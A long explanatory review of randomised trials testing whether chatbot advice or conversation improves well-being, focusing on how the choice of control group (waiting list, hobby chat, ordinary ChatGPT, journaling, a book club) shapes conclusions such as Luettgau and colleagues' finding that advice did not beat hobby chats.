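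*Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* tested whether such patterns depend on how researchers choose and combine trials. It ran 4,281 meta-analyses, covering every reasonable combination of methods and inclusion criteria. Effects were larger when therapy was compared with waiting lists than with usual care or other controls, such as attention placebos.

A simple model helps to explain these differences:

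improvement with the tool = what would have happened anyway + effect of attention and expectation + effect of the content

A control group that gets nothing rules out spontaneous recovery as an explanation for the effect. A perfect attention-matched control also rules out factors that are not specific to any therapy. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites a meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues which estimated that nearly a third of the improvement in depression came from spontaneous recovery and nearly half from these non-specific factors. Rounding these to a third and a half leaves about a sixth for the specific techniques. If people improved by 12 points in total, a trial against no treatment would correctly find an effect of 8 points, and a trial against a perfect attention control would correctly find 2.

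The real parts may not simply add up, because people who find the content useful may also come to expect more from it. The estimates are for depression, and the proportions could be quite different for someone deciding whether to move house.

### No additional benefit and no benefit

Suppose researchers randomly assign 3,000 people to three equal groups. One group has no chat, one has a casual chat with a language model, and one asks the same model for advice on a personal problem. A month later, average well-being in both the casual-chat group and the advice group is 0.10 standard deviations higher than in the no-chat group.

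The difference between advice and casual chat is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 SD, so advice has no benefit beyond that of casual chat. The difference between advice and no chat is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 SD, so people who asked for advice are better off than if they had not used the model. Someone who saw only the first comparison might wrongly report that AI advice does nothing for well-being.

A trial with only the two chat groups could not detect this mistake, because very different situations give the same result.

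| Situation | No chat | Casual chat | Advice chat | Advice minus casual chat | Advice minus no chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chats help | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Neither has an effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both do harm | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The real results would also be uncertain, because with 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 0.09 SD on either side of each difference. The interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD for advice compared with no chat, and from about −0.09 to 0.09 SD for advice compared with casual chat. The second interval would not rule out a small additional benefit, such as the diluted gain of 0.056 SD calculated in the previous section.

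Even if both groups benefited equally, that would not prove the advice was useless, because they could have benefited for different reasons. A casual chat might remind one person to ring an old friend, while advice might help another sort out a row with a landlord.

If people in the no-chat group had hoped to try the chatbot and were disappointed, their scores might fall by 0.10 SD. The researchers would then see the same 0.10 SD difference between the groups even if neither chat had helped anyone.

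Avins, Cherkin and colleagues (2012), in *Should we reconsider the routine use of placebo controls in clinical research?*, give a similar example of an insomnia supplement that works no better than a placebo, though both work better than usual care alone. Dr Smith compares the supplement with the placebo, finds no difference and rejects it. Dr Jones compares it with usual care, finds that her patients sleep better and starts prescribing it. Their results are compatible, even though the two doctors seem to disagree. Avins and colleagues point out the same pattern in many actual trials of acupuncture for pain, where real and sham acupuncture differed little and both had better results than usual care.

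### Choosing a control and reporting it

Avins and colleagues think Dr Jones's approach is sometimes better, because patients care about feeling better, not about the mechanism. They also give the main objections. Companies would welcome more comparisons with usual care, because products with no specific effect would be more likely to pass. Treatments also carry risks, and few people would accept surgery for a placebo effect. Likewise, if casual chat and advice raise well-being equally, but advice occasionally leads someone to resign from a good job, casual chat is the better choice.

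Avins and colleagues recommend a placebo control when the main aim is to explain how a treatment works, or when there is a serious danger that people who know what they received will give biased answers. Both conditions could apply to a trial of whether a chatbot's advice improves self-reported well-being. But someone deciding whether to use the chatbot at all needs a comparison with not using it, so a trial would need two control groups to serve both purposes.

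Researchers should justify their choice of control before the trial starts. Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) say in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that a trial's protocol, its written plan, should explain this choice and describe the control in enough detail for others to repeat it. If the control is usual care, the protocol should also describe what that care consists of, how the researchers will track it, and whether the other group will receive it too. In one of their examples, a trial with frail older people, the researchers recorded the services that both groups used.

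Not all protocols explain the choice of control. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite two reviews of protocols from 2016, in which 76% of 108 protocols and 83% of 292 did so. SPIRIT does not specify which control to use, so a protocol can meet the standard and still describe a poor comparison. For others to be able to repeat a casual chat with a language model, a protocol would presumably need to give the model's version and instructions, and the topics and length of the conversation.

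## The trial of AI personal advice against conversation about hobbies

Luettgau and colleagues published details of their trial of personal advice, including the version of GPT-4o, its instructions in each group and the length of the chats. These details matter because the paper's title ends "but it does not improve their well-being", which is a broader claim than a comparison with chats about hobbies can support.

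### How the trial worked

In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,309 adults living in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded seven who seemed to be using another AI system to write their messages. The remaining 2,302 were broadly representative of the UK population.

Suppose one participant is a woman named Joan. She fills in questionnaires about her mood, health and well-being. She then chooses to talk about health rather than careers or relationships, and answers 16 questions about it, such as whether she smokes or often feels tired. She says she has trouble sleeping. The researchers randomly assign her to one of nine groups of about 256 people, and she chats with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. She repeats the questionnaires right afterwards and again two to three weeks later, when she also reports whether she followed the advice.

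In eight of the nine groups, Joan would talk about her sleep. GPT-4o's instructions in these groups varied in three ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

- **Safety:** GPT-4o received either a brief instruction to keep the user safe or a long list of rules, such as referring people to an expert when it lacked the right expertise.
- **Actionability:** GPT-4o could give any kind of advice, or had to suggest specific steps, such as avoiding coffee in the hours before bed.
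- **Personal information:** GPT-4o either did or did not receive the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

The labels simplify two of these differences. GPT-4o was also instructed to act like a good friend when it could give any kind of advice, and like a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician when it had to give specific steps. Even in the groups without personal information, GPT-4o received the person's answer to a question about their problem. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding background when the model already had this answer.

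The ninth group was the control group, in which people talked about a hobby or interest. GPT-4o had few instructions for this group beyond discussing the topic for 20 minutes. Luettgau and colleagues chose this control to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of any friendly conversation. They report that people answered the 16 questions before randomisation. If so, Joan could have spent several minutes thinking about her health and then talked about gardening.

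About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between groups. In an automated check, 98.5% of the conversations stayed on the assigned kind of topic.

### Turning 90 questions into one score

The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, life satisfaction, social life, feelings about work and current mood. Luettgau and colleagues used factor analysis to combine 90 of the questions into one well-being score. Factor analysis starts from the fact that answers tend to move together. For example, people who say they are cheerful usually also report less worry and fewer aches. The method treats each answer as partly the result of a hidden quantity, here general well-being:

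answer = loading × well-being + everything else that affects the answer

The loading measures how closely a question tracks the hidden quantity, and questions with high loadings count for more in the score. The researchers limited the analysis to one such quantity. They estimated the loadings from the answers people gave before the chat and applied the same loadings to the two later sets of answers. The outcome for each person was the later score minus the score before the chat.

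This single factor explained 27.3% of the variation in people's answers. The rest reflects random noise and things specific to one question or a few. Using a single score prevents researchers from picking the best result out of ten questionnaires. But Joan could start sleeping much better while her overall score hardly moved. Luettgau and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the score includes the four-question sleep scale, which appears in some of their lists but not others.

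The depression and anxiety questionnaires in this trial suit the follow-up better than the measurement straight after the chat, because their standard forms ask about the previous two weeks, which a 20-minute conversation can't change. Any immediate difference between the groups probably came from questions about how people felt at that moment.

Luettgau and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between people, so their results can't be converted to SD units and compared directly with those of the decision aid trials. The results below are in points on the trial's own scale.

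### How many people followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The difference is 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). The intervals in this trial are Bayesian, so each has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the researchers' statistical model is right.

People were slightly more likely to follow the advice when GPT-4o had their personal information (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%). The interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The safety and actionability instructions had no clear effect.

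People were more likely to follow advice about health (73.0%) than about relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). All three figures are below the overall rate of 75.6%, even though these topics made up most of the advice conversations. The researchers do not explain the difference, but they may have left different people out of each calculation.

Luettgau and colleagues were more concerned that people seemed willing to follow advice on serious matters. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% still followed the advice. The rate stayed above 60% when an automated grader judged that acting on the advice would have major consequences, be hard to undo or take a lot of time. The researchers conclude that people do not rely on AI less when more is at stake. The worry is reasonable, but following advice about a severe problem is not reckless if the advice is to see a doctor. The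 researchers also say that most people raised fairly low-stakes issues.

The 16-point difference may partly reflect how much advice each group received. Another automated grader found about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange in the hobby chats and considerably more in the advice chats. A participant who received ten suggestions and acted on one might well say she had followed the advice, while someone who received two would have fewer suggestions to act on.

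All these figures rely on people's own reports. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have remembered wrongly or given the answer that made them look good. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing advice on a decision the researchers could observe. Vanessa Cheung worked on both studies. The researchers asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's choice. Some people first discussed the decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone.

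People rated GPT-5.5 about 0.9 standard deviations more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. However, the average donation was £25.80 after a chat with GPT-5.5, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When GPT-5.5 suggested an amount, the suggestion averaged about £37, well above the average donation in that group.

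This does not show that Luettgau's participants exaggerated, since a tip about sleep is easier to accept than a suggestion to give away money. The donation experiment was also fairly small. Based on its test statistics, the interval for GPT-5.5 compared with no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, and changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. But the experiment shows that people can think highly of AI advice without acting very differently on average, which is a good reason to check what they do as well as what they report.

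### Well-being after the chat and at follow-up

The table gives the differences in well-being between groups, with 95% intervals. Each compares changes since before the chat.

| Comparison | Straight after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| All advice groups minus hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with personal information minus hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

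People who had discussed a problem were worse off immediately afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had almost disappeared by the follow-up.

Luettgau and colleagues write in their results that talking about a problem initially "even made people feel worse", but in their discussion they write that conversations temporarily boosted well-being, whether people discussed problems or interests. Comparing the groups can't show which is right, because the advice groups would score lower than the control group whether their well-being fell or rose by less.

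At the follow-up, the researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Answers were about the same in the advice groups and the control group. In both, people who had followed the advice scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. That gap is hard to interpret, because the question makes little sense to someone who followed no advice.

Averages can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted those whose symptoms got worse on two short questionnaires, one on depression and one on anxiety. People counted as worse if they had crossed the threshold for a possible disorder or their score had risen by at least two points. About 6–8% of people in each group got worse, and the researchers found no sign of a difference between groups. Some people's symptoms get worse in any two or three weeks, so this does not mean that the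 chats harmed them. But the trial could have missed a modest harm. With about 243 people from the control group at the follow-up, it could not rule out a rate in the advice groups about 3 percentage points higher or lower than in the control group.

### Whether personal information helped

At the follow-up, well-being was 0.05 points higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08) in people whose GPT-4o had personal information than in people whose GPT-4o did not. The group with personal information did no better than the control group, who chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suggest that personal information only offset a negative effect of discussing problems. Their explanation is consistent with the results, which imply that advice without personal information left people about 0.05 points below the control group.

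The extra people who followed the advice can't easily explain this benefit. Personal information raised the number of followers by only 4.1 in every 100. If they accounted for all of the 0.05 points, each of them would have to gain about 1.2 points:

0.05 ÷ 0.041 ≈ 1.2

That is more than ten times the difference in well-being between people who followed the advice and those who did not. More plausibly, better-tailored advice also helped people who would have followed it anyway.

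The other possibility is chance, since this was one of several comparisons between the eight advice groups. For a similar analysis of people's ratings, Luettgau and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons. This can be true when a model assumes that the groups are probably similar and pulls extreme results towards the average. Their model estimates each group's average separately and starts from very broad assumptions, so it offers little of this protection.

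Other evidence gives little support for a benefit. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial by Kirk and others in which letting a chatbot use past conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health. The result in Luettgau's trial needs repeating before anyone treats it as a reason to give chatbots more personal information.

### Why followers felt better

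People who followed the advice had higher well-being than people who did not. The same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies.

| Followers minus non-followers | Straight after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Hobbies group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

The trial doesn't show that following the advice made people happier, because the researchers randomised participants to conversations, and participants then chose whether to follow the advice. Suppose GPT-4o tells two lonely men to join a running club. One is getting over the flu, so he has more energy each week. He joins the club and reports feeling better, but he would have felt better anyway. The other is getting more depressed and stays at home.

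The column for straight after the chat is good evidence that something like this happened. Followers were already ahead then, before they could have acted on any advice, so following it can't have caused that part of the difference. Perhaps they were more motivated to change or had enjoyed the conversation more. The difference then grew by 0.06 points in the advice groups and 0.04 in the hobbies group. Acting on the advice could have caused this growth, but so could anything else that set the followers apart.

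Luettgau and colleagues give the same warning about cause and effect. They add that people who like to please researchers might report both following the advice and feeling better. Levitt avoided this kind of problem by nudging people towards a change with a coin toss. The random assignment to advice or hobbies can't serve the same purpose, because it also changed what people talked about.

### Whether the hobbies chat was a fair comparison

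The hobbies chat matched the advice chats for time and model, but the groups differed in at least two important ways. They discussed different topics, and the advice group received much more advice.

These two differences could cancel out. Suppose thinking about debts or a failing marriage lowers well-being by 0.05 points, and good advice raises it by 0.05. The advice groups would then score the same as a control group whose conversation had no effect, even though the advice had helped. Nobody in the trial discussed a problem without getting advice about it, so the results can't separate the two effects. The lower well-being straight after the chat makes this explanation more plausible, though hobbies may simply be a pleasant subject.

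Much of the control group also received and followed advice. Under the researchers' instructions, suggestions such as which board games someone might enjoy counted as advice. Trying a new game is easy and fun, and it might improve a person's mood as much as a tip about time management.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the whole difference of 0.11 points between followers and non-followers was an effect of following advice, and that advice about hobbies was worth just as much. The advice groups had 16 more followers per 100 people, so their average benefit over the control group would be:

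0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02 points

The interval at the follow-up runs from −0.07 to 0.04, so the trial could not have distinguished this benefit from no benefit.

Now suppose instead that following advice about hobbies did nothing, while following advice about a problem was still worth 0.11 points. The average benefit would be:

0.756 × 0.11 ≈ 0.08 points

This is above the top of the interval. The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that acting on advice about a problem brings a clear benefit and acting on advice about a hobby brings none, unless discussing the problem did harm that lasted until the follow-up.

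The trial had no group without a chat, so it can't show whether both kinds of chat helped equally or neither helped. Luettgau and colleagues report that well-being was roughly back to its starting level in both groups at the follow-up, which makes a lasting benefit from either kind of chat less likely. This evidence is weak, but participants had not joined the trial at an especially bad time, so there is no strong reason to expect that their well-being would have changed much without the chats.

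The abstract concludes that personal advice "shows no additional well-being benefit over casual conversations". The results support this, at least for benefits larger than about 0.04 points. The title omits the comparison and so suggests that advice has no benefit, which the trial did not test.

### How small an effect the trial could detect

Luettgau and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many people they needed, but chose a sample similar in size to those of related studies. Akbulut and colleagues decided before their trial that the smallest effect worth detecting was 0.3 SD, and calculated that 380 people per group would give them at least a 90% chance of finding it. A threshold of 0.3 SD would be far too large for the diluted benefits one might expect from better decisions, but because they stated it, readers can dispute it.

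The missing calculation matters less once the results are in, because the interval shows which effects remain plausible. At the follow-up, the largest plausible advantage of advice over hobbies was 0.04 points, less than the 0.05 points that the researchers describe as a benefit of personal information. By that standard, the interval is fairly narrow. However, the missing calculation would have provided a reason to think that 0.04 points is too little to matter.

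The trial is more precise than its control group of 256 people might suggest. People's scores were very stable, with a correlation of at least 0.89 between any two measurements. As a result, changes in score varied much less between people than the scores themselves:

SD of changes = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − 0.89)) ≈ 0.47 × SD of scores

The required sample size grows with the square of the spread, so comparing changes in scores gave about the same precision as comparing only final scores would have with four or five times as many people. But the scores may also have been so stable because a total from 90 broad questions is slow to reflect real changes in someone's life.

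Dividing people into nine equal groups reduced this precision. The comparison for personal information had about 1,000 people on each side, but the control group had only a ninth of the sample. Putting half of the 2,302 people in the control group would have narrowed the interval for advice compared with hobbies by more than a third.

### Who the results apply to

The researchers paid participants at least £12 an hour and asked them to choose a problem, rather than recruiting people who were already looking for help. Some presumably had nothing pressing to discuss, so even perfect advice could do little for them. Someone who opens a chatbot because their partner has just left might gain much more from good advice and lose much more from bad advice. Luettgau and colleagues say the results are hard to apply to vulnerable people or to long periods of use, which they avoided testing for ethical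 reasons.

Each person also had only one conversation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had personal information about them. That trial was about attitudes and behaviour towards AI more than well-being, but it shows that a single session can miss changes that build up over repeated use.

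A second, smaller AI system checked each of GPT-4o's replies before participants saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a new one if the check flagged it as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (just under 1%) would have seen at least one. So few people could hardly have changed average well-being, but the filter limits what the trial can show about rare, serious harm. Luettgau and colleagues note this limit and warn against concluding that AI advice is generally safe.

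The filter may also have missed some harmful replies. It reached 96% accuracy in tests, but the researchers had removed examples of middling harm and those on which the experts disagreed most. The experts often disagreed, scoring only 0.11 for mental health advice and 0.35 for medical advice on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Finally, the trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more than a year old when the trial ran. A newer model might give better advice, or might be more persuasive without being more useful.

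### A larger version and the press coverage

The researchers have since dealt with part of this last problem. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, reports that they released a fourth version of the paper in August 2026 with 6,474 UK adults. Participants talked to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B or Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the eight advice groups, 75–79% followed the advice, compared with 55.4% in the control group. With all three models, people who had discussed a problem were again no better off after two to three weeks than people who had discussed a hobby.

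The larger version also resolves the contradiction about how people felt straight after the chat. Well-being rose in both groups and then returned to its earlier level, so the lower score in the advice groups seems to reflect a smaller improvement. The claim that discussing problems made people feel worse was too strong.

The same result with Gemini 3 Pro makes it less likely that the first result was due to an outdated model. If a ninth of all participants were again in the control group, that group had about 720 people, and the intervals should be about 40% narrower. But the same team ran the test, so it is not an independent replication, and the 6,474 people probably include the original 2,302. The main weaknesses of the design also remain. The control group still talked about hobbies, and people still reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice.

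In the larger version, 0.33% of replies were potentially harmful before filtering, a higher rate than in the earlier version. The share of people who would have seen one hardly changed, at 1.13%. The newly added models may have produced such replies more often, or the researchers may have counted them differently, since the earlier rate came from a manual review and the later one, according to the website, came from the automated filter.

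Press coverage has mostly left out the comparison with hobbies. 山下 (2026) reported on the trial for the Japanese news site ITmedia under the headline *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, which says that about 80% of people did what the AI told them but were no happier. The headline does not mention what the other group did.

Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* covers the first version under the heading "The advice usually doesn't improve your wellbeing". It describes all 2,302 participants as asking for advice and does not explain that some were in a control group. The comparison appears only in a quotation from the paper that mentions "casual interests". The article also cites the trial to support its claim that people are better off with a human therapist, although nobody in the trial talked to one.

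## Well-being in other chatbot trials, by type of control

Several other teams have tested whether chatbots make people feel better, and their results range from a large benefit to none. People in the control groups joined a waiting list, wrote a sentence or two about their feelings, talked to a different version of the same chatbot, or received a children's book every month.

### A waiting list

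Heinz and colleagues (2025) found one of the largest benefits. They tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a language model they had trained on mental health conversations put together by experts. The Mental Elf's blog post *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes the design. The 210 participants had clinical symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot, with a daily prompt, while the other 104 waited for access. Therabot users kept access for another four weeks without prompts. They averaged 260 messages and about six hours of use, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*.

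After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire, had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, a difference of 3.50 points. If these averages cover the 142 participants who had depression, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 5.5 points. The difference lasted to eight weeks, when scores had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. Anxiety was also lower in the Therabot group, by 0.84 SD at four weeks (interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 SD at eight weeks (0.32 to 1.26). Worries about weight were lower by 0.82 SD (0.26 to 1.37) at four weeks and 0.63 SD (0.07 to 1.18) at eight weeks.

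Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), a news item from the researchers' university, reports a different figure, a 51% fall in users' depressive symptoms. That is the change within the Therabot group alone. If it refers to the fall of 7.93 points at eight weeks, users started at about 15.5 points (7.93 ÷ 0.51). The waiting list, which did not have Therabot, improved by 4.22 points, more than half as much. From the same starting point, that would be a 27% reduction.

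The waiting list may also have made Therabot look better than it is. In the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled, people on waiting lists improved 0.27 SD less than people receiving usual care. Subtracting this from Therabot's effect on anxiety at four weeks leaves about 0.57 SD, which is still a medium effect. This estimate is rough because the 0.27 SD comes from trials of psychotherapy for depression.

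Some of the benefit may also have come from expecting to improve, or from six hours of sympathetic conversation, rather than from the therapy techniques. Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user mentioning suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Heinz and colleagues tried to give both groups similar contact with staff, but people on the waiting list had no chatbot to write to at any hour. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health recommends that future trials use an active control.

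A waiting-list trial with new mothers also had good results. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* reports on 184 women who had given birth in the previous six months and had symptoms of depression or anxiety. The women who used Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, were already doing better after two weeks. At six weeks, the effects were large on several questionnaires.

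### No chat and ordinary ChatGPT in the same trial

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used two control groups in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. Their 147 participants were not in psychiatric treatment. They asked 44 people to have nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, an app in which a language model helps the user find a small step towards solving a problem. They asked another 60 to have nine conversations of at least ten minutes with ordinary ChatGPT over the same period. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

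The table shows the differences between groups in SD units, with 95% intervals. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms, except in the last row, where positive numbers mean higher well-being.

| Outcome | ChatMind minus no chat | ChatGPT minus no chat | ChatMind minus ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |
| Depression (second scale) | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) | −0.13 (−0.51 to 0.25) |
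| Anxiety | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
| Well-being | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

The therapy chatbot ChatMind helped with depression more than no chat did, but ChatGPT seems to have helped about as much as ChatMind.

The evidence for either benefit is fairly weak. Scores improved on the PHQ-9 but not on the second depression scale, which also measures how far depression interferes with daily life. The ChatMind result was only just significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.046), and the researchers did not correct the ChatGPT result. The improvements of 2.7 and 2.5 points are also smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change that matters to patients. Many people dropped out, but the article's figures conflict. The text gives 92 people at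 the follow-up, while a table lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71.

The control group with no chat was in effect a waiting list, because the researchers promised everyone access to ChatMind after the three weeks. They also asked this group not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. They told the other control group, which used ChatGPT, to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that casual conversation relieves depression.

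For well-being, the trial leaves almost everything open. The interval for ChatMind against no chat runs from a small harm to a medium-sized benefit.

### Writing about the same subject

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared talking to a chatbot with writing alone. In the chatbot group, 334 people had three five-minute conversations on randomly chosen topics, such as gratitude, guilt or a time when they felt depressed. In the comparison group, 193 people spent about a minute writing on each of 12 topics. After each topic, everyone rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

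People were happier after chatting than after writing. The researchers' test statistic implies a difference of about 0.5 SD (interval about 0.3 to 0.7). The difference was about 7 points out of 100 larger for unpleasant topics than for pleasant ones (roughly 4 to 10).

The researchers used a second language model to rate the tone of each message. The chatbot partly matched the user's tone but was nearly always more positive. When the topic was unpleasant, users' messages became more positive as the conversation went on. A user might begin with a painful memory and a few minutes later write about what they had learned from it.

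Heffner and colleagues call the comparison activity journaling, and chose it because earlier research had found that it can be therapeutic. But the average entry was only 12 words long, much shorter than a normal journal entry. People in the writing group also moved quickly through all 12 topics, including every unpleasant one, whereas people in the chat group had five minutes on each of three topics. Some of the difference in results could come from this difference in pace. Some could also come from the people themselves, if the researchers recruited the two groups separately. However, people in both groups wrote very similar things before the chatbot had replied, and the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for depression, age, gender and education.

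In the hobbies trial, people who had discussed a problem felt less good straight afterwards than people who had discussed a hobby. That is compatible with Heffner and colleagues' result because the two trials made different comparisons. Heffner and colleagues kept the subject the same and varied whether participants got a reply, while Luettgau and colleagues varied the subject. Talking to a chatbot about a divorce could leave someone happier than writing about it alone, but less happy than talking about gardening.

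### A different style or topic of chat

In some trials, every participant uses a chatbot, and the researchers vary how it talks or what people talk about. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, including Luettgau, ran the largest of these, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

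The researchers made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it wrote. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user. The colder versions were formal and distant. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British political issues.

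People rated their mood just before and just after each conversation. Averaged over the month, the warmer versions improved mood by 2.53 percentage points more than the colder ones (interval 1.37 to 3.69). This advantage shrank over time because the mood effect fell by 0.12 points per session with the warmer versions and by 0.04 with the colder ones. If both declined steadily, the gap would have narrowed from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

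After four weeks, people who had used the warmer versions were no healthier emotionally or socially than people who had used the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into a score for emotional health, and questionnaires on loneliness and social contact into a score for social health. The difference between warmer and colder versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health excludes even the diluted gain of 0.056 SD that one might expect from better decisions. However, it excludes a gain of that size only for warmth, which is not the main thing a good adviser offers.

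People who had discussed emotional topics unexpectedly ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues used a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questionnaires a month later. Compared with a single conversation, daily emotional conversations made no difference (0.01 SD, −0.04 to 0.07), while daily political ones seemed to help (0.09 SD). The researchers therefore suggest that people who talked about their feelings missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed.

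That explanation needs better evidence, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two trials. Their reported interval for the 0.09 SD benefit (0.08 to 0.25) must also contain a mistake, because the estimate should lie near the middle. It would be a little surprising if debating policy with a chatbot improved mental health.

Users of the warmer versions were also sadder when conversations ended, by 6 percentage points, and keener to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5). Wanting to keep using a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it has improved someone's life.

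Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial at MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and participants averaged about two and a half hours in total. One group received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another received an impersonal topic, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and a third talked about whatever they liked.

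People assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier than people who chose their own (a difference of 0.03, P = 0.02). The P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005 to 0.055. If the difference is in points on the trial's four-point loneliness scale, it is about 0.04 SD, too small to notice. People assigned personal topics were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

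The loneliness result depends on an adjustment for how long people chatted each day. The assigned topic affected chat time, since people who chose their own topics chatted for about six minutes a day and people assigned personal topics for about five. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the comparison between randomised groups, and even a small distortion could produce a difference of 0.03.

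Loneliness fell slightly during the month, averaged over all the groups. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall. People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end, but participants chose how long to chat, and lonelier people may have chosen to chat for longer.

When a trial compares two chatbots, participants need not know which one is the control, which removes much of the bias that their expectations could cause. In the double-blind trial reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 81 people used a version of Woebot with generative AI and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules.

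### A monthly children's book

The longest trial tested Rosie, a chatbot for new and expectant mothers. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, which describes an earlier pilot, explains that the chatbot answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development from a store of health information. Norell and colleagues published the full trial in *JAMA Network Open*, and Gallagher (2026) reports its results in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. The full trial's 400 participants came from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States and were pregnant or caring for a baby under six months old.

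Half of the participants had access to Rosie. The other half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month. According to Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers expected them to read the book with their baby, or on their own if they were still pregnant. They could also contact the study's staff. The trial therefore compared Rosie with a small extra activity, rather than with mothers' usual care alone.

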